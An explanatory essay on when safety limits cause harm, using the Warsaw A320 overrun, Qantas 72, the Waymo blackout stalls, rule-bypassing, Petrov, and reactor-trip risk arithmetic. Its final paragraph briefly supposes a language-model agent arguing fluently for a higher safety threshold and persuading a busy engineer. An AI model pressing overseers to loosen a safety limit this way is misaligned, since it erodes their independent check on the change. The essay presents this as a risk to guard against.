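A limit that prevents accidents can also cause them by blocking the right action, responding to a false reading, or stopping a system where stopping is dangerous. People may also bypass a limit they find unreasonable. An owner who wants to loosen a limit should first find out which of these problems is occurring, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

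### A rule that blocks the right action

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. The crew had heard reports of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and approached faster than usual, but did not react to signs that the wind was now behind them. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left wheels 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

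During those 9 seconds, software blocked the thrust reversers and the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift. The spoilers could extend only if the landing gear on each side carried at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning at the equivalent of 72 knots. The reversers needed weight on both sides. But the aircraft was moving fast enough that its wings still carried most of its weight, and the wheels slid on the water instead of turning. The crew could not override the software. The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and one pilot and one passenger died.

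Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the landing to find out how much the delay mattered. The aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop. Without the delay, and with everything else unchanged, it would have stopped in 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. It would also have stopped in time, in 2,225 metres, if the crew had kept within the airline's own limits for speed and tailwind. The official report gives the crew's decisions as the cause, but adds that the aircraft's design affected their actions. Leyman thinks looking for a single cause is not useful.

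His analysis also found that the speed limits in the landing logic and the airline's manual were poorly matched. The logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed crews to add 20 knots in wind shear, which left a margin of only 3 knots in gusty weather, while Airbus's own manual allowed 15. Flight 2904 was 29 knots too fast just before landing. Someone who had compared the airline's manual with the logic could have found this problem before any aircraft encountered it.

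### A rule that acts on false data

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send false readings. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than 2 seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

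The false readings were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing loses lift if this angle is too steep, so lowering the nose would have been right if the readings had been true. The designers had also allowed for faulty sensors. The computers compared the three units, and if one of the two they normally used disagreed with the others, they relied on a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked unless the faulty unit produced several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart, as it did on this flight. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all missed this flaw in how the computers filtered the readings.

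The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, and considered the rate acceptable under the certification rules for an event of this severity. The accident is therefore a poor argument for removing the protection, but it does show that a fixed rule can act on a reading that a person would question. A pilot in level cruise would have had good reason to doubt that the angle of attack had suddenly become dangerous. At the reactor, a loose wire could make the temperature reading jump from 80 °C to 150 °C in a second. No batch heats up that fast, but the trip would still release the quench.

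### A safe stop in the wrong place

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

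In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Its vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the vehicle then drove on by itself.

The harm came from a small share of the stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also says Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. SFCTA says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with vehicles, since Waymo counted only 829 vehicles in the area. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency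 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

Stopping to request help is a sensible fallback when one car can't resolve a situation, but it depends on someone being free to respond. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If all of them had been on duty and all 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, each assistant would have had about 12 requests. At 30 seconds a request, the last cars would have waited about six minutes. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

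Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems fair, since the cars could cross dark junctions and usually did. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. The rule became harmful as the fleet grew.

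Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, and can now mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars in such a region no longer need to send requests about dark signals. This should prevent a repeat, but it addresses only one known event. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake might also block roads and cut the mobile network, which would leave the cars unable to send requests.

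### Rules that people work around

Suppose the reactor's trip ruins a good batch every few months. A frustrated operator might connect a device that sends the trip a steady 80 °C signal. If the device were connected for 5% of the running time, the trip would fail on about 5.4% of demands. That is 11 times the limit, and more reliable parts alone would not bring it within the limit.

Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two views of such behaviour. In the top-down view, rules are fixed and comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and management should suppress violations. In the bottom-up view, workers are experts, and much of their competence is adapting rules to varying situations. A manager with the first view would discipline the operator, while one with the second would ask why the trip kept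 ruining good batches.

There is evidence both for and against letting operators depart from rules. Mascini found that the reasons staff at a coke factory gave for breaking rules cast doubt on the usual assumption that the rules are good and the rule-breakers wrong. But the psychologist James Reason counted seven human actions that led directly to the Chernobyl disaster, and five of them departed from written procedures. At Überlingen, an aircraft whose crew went against the collision-avoidance system's advice collided with one whose crew followed it. Adapting a rule is most dangerous when other people rely on it, or when the person adapting it doesn't know what it is for. Operators may not learn a rule's purpose from experience, since they may see ten needless quenches in a career and never see the runaway reaction that quenching is meant to prevent.

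Hale and Borys propose a compromise that centres rule management on monitoring and changing the rules. At the reactor, the operator could report each needless quench to an engineer, who would have to fix the cause or explain why the trip should stay as it is. Ignoring such complaints can also reduce support for rules that work well. In *Safety regulation*, Hale, Borys and Adams describe a political consensus in several countries that safety regulation stifles industry and encourages petty bureaucracy, which has led to proposals to repeal some regulations.

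### Petrov's decision and what one success can show

People who argue for judgement over rules often cite Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that watched for American missiles by satellite. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles.

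The case shows that a correct decision can depend on knowledge that a warning system lacks. The knowledge that a first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles did not come from the satellite data. The case also shows the value of having a person between a warning and the response to it.

Petrov's single success is very weak evidence of how often such judgement succeeds. With one success and no failures, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. An officer who tossed a coin would have had an even chance of the same result, and one who dismissed every warning would certainly have reached it. Distinguishing good judgement from a habit of dismissing warnings would also require seeing how the officer responded to a real attack. Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at about fifty-fifty.

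People also judge the decision knowing how it turned out. Mascini warns that knowing an action's consequences makes it harder to judge blame fairly, and this must apply to praise as well. If five missiles had really been on their way, the same reasoning would look reckless.

Part of Petrov's reasoning could also become a rule. A procedure that required a second kind of sensor to confirm any satellite warning would have led to the same decision that night, whoever was on duty. When an operator was right to depart from a procedure, it helps to work out what they knew and whether the procedure could include it.

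### What to measure

Accidents at the reactor should be far too rare to show whether its limits are too tight, so the owner needs to count more frequent events.

| Measure | What to count at the reactor | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious trips | Quenches when the batch was in no danger | A quench that worked early may look needless afterwards |
| Correct actions blocked | Refused commands that a simulation finds safe | The simulation may be wrong, and people stop trying what the system always refuses |
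| Time outside the operating domain | Hours with an unapproved recipe, weight or feed rate | No sensor detects some departures, such as impure ingredients |
| Overrides | Every bypass, with its reason and result | A count of zero may mean that people hide them |
| Harm during fallback | Injuries, leaks and near misses from the quench until the next normal batch | Serious harm is too rare to count directly |

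Spurious trips are the quickest to measure. If a reactor runs for three years without one, its owner can be 95% confident that they happen less than once a year on average. Blocked actions are harder to judge, because someone has to work out what would have happened if the system had allowed them. Leyman's model of the Warsaw landing is a good example.

Stoppage counts depend on how a stoppage is defined. California's regulator counts a stop as a "stoppage event" if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that telling whether the help was necessary sometimes requires an expert review of the stop. It also says its 1,593 stops included some for ordinary reasons, such as a congested merge.

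The objection is reasonable, but the count can also understate the harm. A car that waits three minutes in a quiet street counts the same as one that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. That figure would come closer to measuring the harm during fallback. Operators should agree on such measures with the emergency services before an incident, and record them automatically.

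### When needless quenches break the safety target

Suppose the reactor's owner adopts a new recipe that is safe up to 110 °C, unlike the recipe that runs away at 95 °C. The new recipe's temperature peaks at 95 °C and then falls by itself, but the trip acts at 93 °C, so it quenches every healthy batch. The owner makes two such batches a year.

Each quench leaves cold, partly reacted ingredients in the vessel. Suppose that each restart has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident, because the leftovers might all react at once when the vessel warms up. The two needless quenches then cause

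2 × 0.00001 = 0.00002 accidents a year

This is twice the tolerable rate of 0.00001, before counting any other source of danger. The table adds the other sources, using the trip that is tested yearly and fails on 0.0044 of demands.

| Source of accidents | Calculation | Accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling, relief valve and trip all fail | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.0044 | 8.8 |
| Restarts after genuine quenches | 0.2 × 0.00001 | 2 |
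| Restarts after needless quenches | 2 × 0.00001 | 20 |
| Total | | 30.8 |
| Tolerable rate | | 10 |

The plant's total risk is therefore about three times the target, and most of it comes from a safety device that works as specified. Even without the new recipe, the total would be 10.8, slightly above the target, because restarts after genuine quenches also count.

Disconnecting the trip would be far worse, because the cooling and the relief valve would then fail together 2,000 times in a million years, about 65 times the present total. The owner should keep the trip and eliminate the needless quenches.

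The simplest way is to change the process. If adding the ingredients more slowly lowered the peak to 88 °C, the thermometer would read at most 90 °C and the trip would not activate. Testing the trip's hardware twice a year instead of once would halve the first row of the table to 4.4 and reduce the total to 6.4. These changes would make batches longer and require more maintenance, but they would not weaken any protection.

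### Remedies and the risks they bring back

If the owner can't change the process, there are other ways to make a limit less rigid. Each brings back some of the risk the limit was meant to remove.

| Remedy | Most useful against | Risk it brings back |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checked sensors | False data | A missed danger, if the sensors share a fault or the comparison has a flaw |
| Graded fallbacks | Harmful or costly stops | Too little time left for the strongest response |
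| Limits that vary with conditions | Rules that block right actions | The wrong limit for the actual conditions |
| Logged overrides | Situations the rule's authors missed | A mistaken person removes the protection |
| Judgement in an advisory role | Poor rules, before they cause harm | Convincing but wrong advice |

The benefit of cross-checking depends on how many sensors have to agree. Suppose a thermometer misses one overheating event in 500 and reads falsely high once every ten years, and a technician corrects each false reading within a day. If the thermometers fail independently, the arrangements compare as follows.

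| Arrangement | Overheating events missed | Spurious trips from false readings |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 years |
| Two, either can trip | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 5 years |
| Two, both must agree | 1 in 250 | 1 in 18,000 years |
| Three, any two must agree | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 6,000 years |

Compared with using one thermometer, requiring two to agree almost eliminates false alarms but doubles missed events, while using three reduces both. However, if residue coated all three in just one in 50 of the cases where a single thermometer misses the danger, they would miss one event in 25,000. The Qantas flight also had three units, and the flaw was in the logic that compared them. According to ATSB (2011), false data from any one unit cannot affect the redesigned logic. Cross-checking would not help with the new recipe, because all three thermometers would correctly read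 about 95 °C.

Graded fallbacks start with a milder response. During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, which blocks less traffic than stopping in a junction. But a car has to keep driving to reach a parking place, even when the right action is uncertain. At the reactor, a limiter that closes the feed valve at 86 °C leaves 2 minutes and 20 seconds before the fastest batch reaches 93 °C. With the new recipe, closing the valve might slow the reaction enough to avoid a quench.

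The milder step must come before the quench without delaying it. Suppose the owner left the first response at 93 °C and allowed it 2 minutes to work before the quench. If the thermometer read 2 °C too low, the contents would be at 95 °C when the first response began. They could reach 101 °C before the quench opened, and 116 °C before it took effect.

A limit that varies with conditions would suit the new recipe if the recipe heats up slowly. If the chemists show that it heats by at most 1 °C a minute after a cooling failure, its trip point can be 110 − (1 × 5) − 2 = 103 °C. A normal batch would read at most 97 °C, so it would not cause a trip. But if an operator selected the new recipe and loaded the old one, the trip might not act until the contents were at 105 °C, and they could then reach 110 °C in 1 minute and 40 seconds, long before the quench took effect.

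The owner can calculate how often such a mix-up is acceptable. The trip's hardware leaves only about 0.0006 of its allowance for other failures, so even if the design had no other faults, the wrong limit could be in force for no more than about one batch in 1,700. Checking the weight and scanning the label of every drum might achieve this, but the scan would miss a supplier's labelling mistake. Waymo's outage notices have a similar weakness, because a notice for the wrong area could stop cars from asking for confirmation where they needed it.

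After the Warsaw accident, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override might have helped flight 2904, whose pilot noticed the brakes weren't working and asked his colleague for help. But it would also let a crew use the reversers in the air if they wrongly believed they had landed. An override that let operators cancel the reactor's quench would be difficult to justify. If they wrongly cancelled it in one of every 100 genuine emergencies, the trip's failure rate would rise from 0.0044 to about 0.014, nearly three times the limit.

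A safer arrangement would let an engineer approve a change to the limit before a batch but let nobody cancel a quench once it was due. Each approval should apply to one batch, require a second signature and be logged. Operators could still release the quench by hand, because an unnecessary quench is much less dangerous than a missed one. If the log showed repeated approvals for the same recipe, the owner would know that the limit needed a permanent correction, as long as nobody treated the signatures as a formality.

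The language-model agent can also advise engineers at the same stage. A warning that the new recipe's peak would trigger the quench could have prevented the needless quenches. But engineers would learn to ignore an agent that raised many false concerns, and one that argued fluently for a higher threshold might persuade a busy engineer to approve it. The engineer should therefore recalculate the trip point from the chemists' measured heating rate, and accept the new threshold only if a colleague reaches the same figure.
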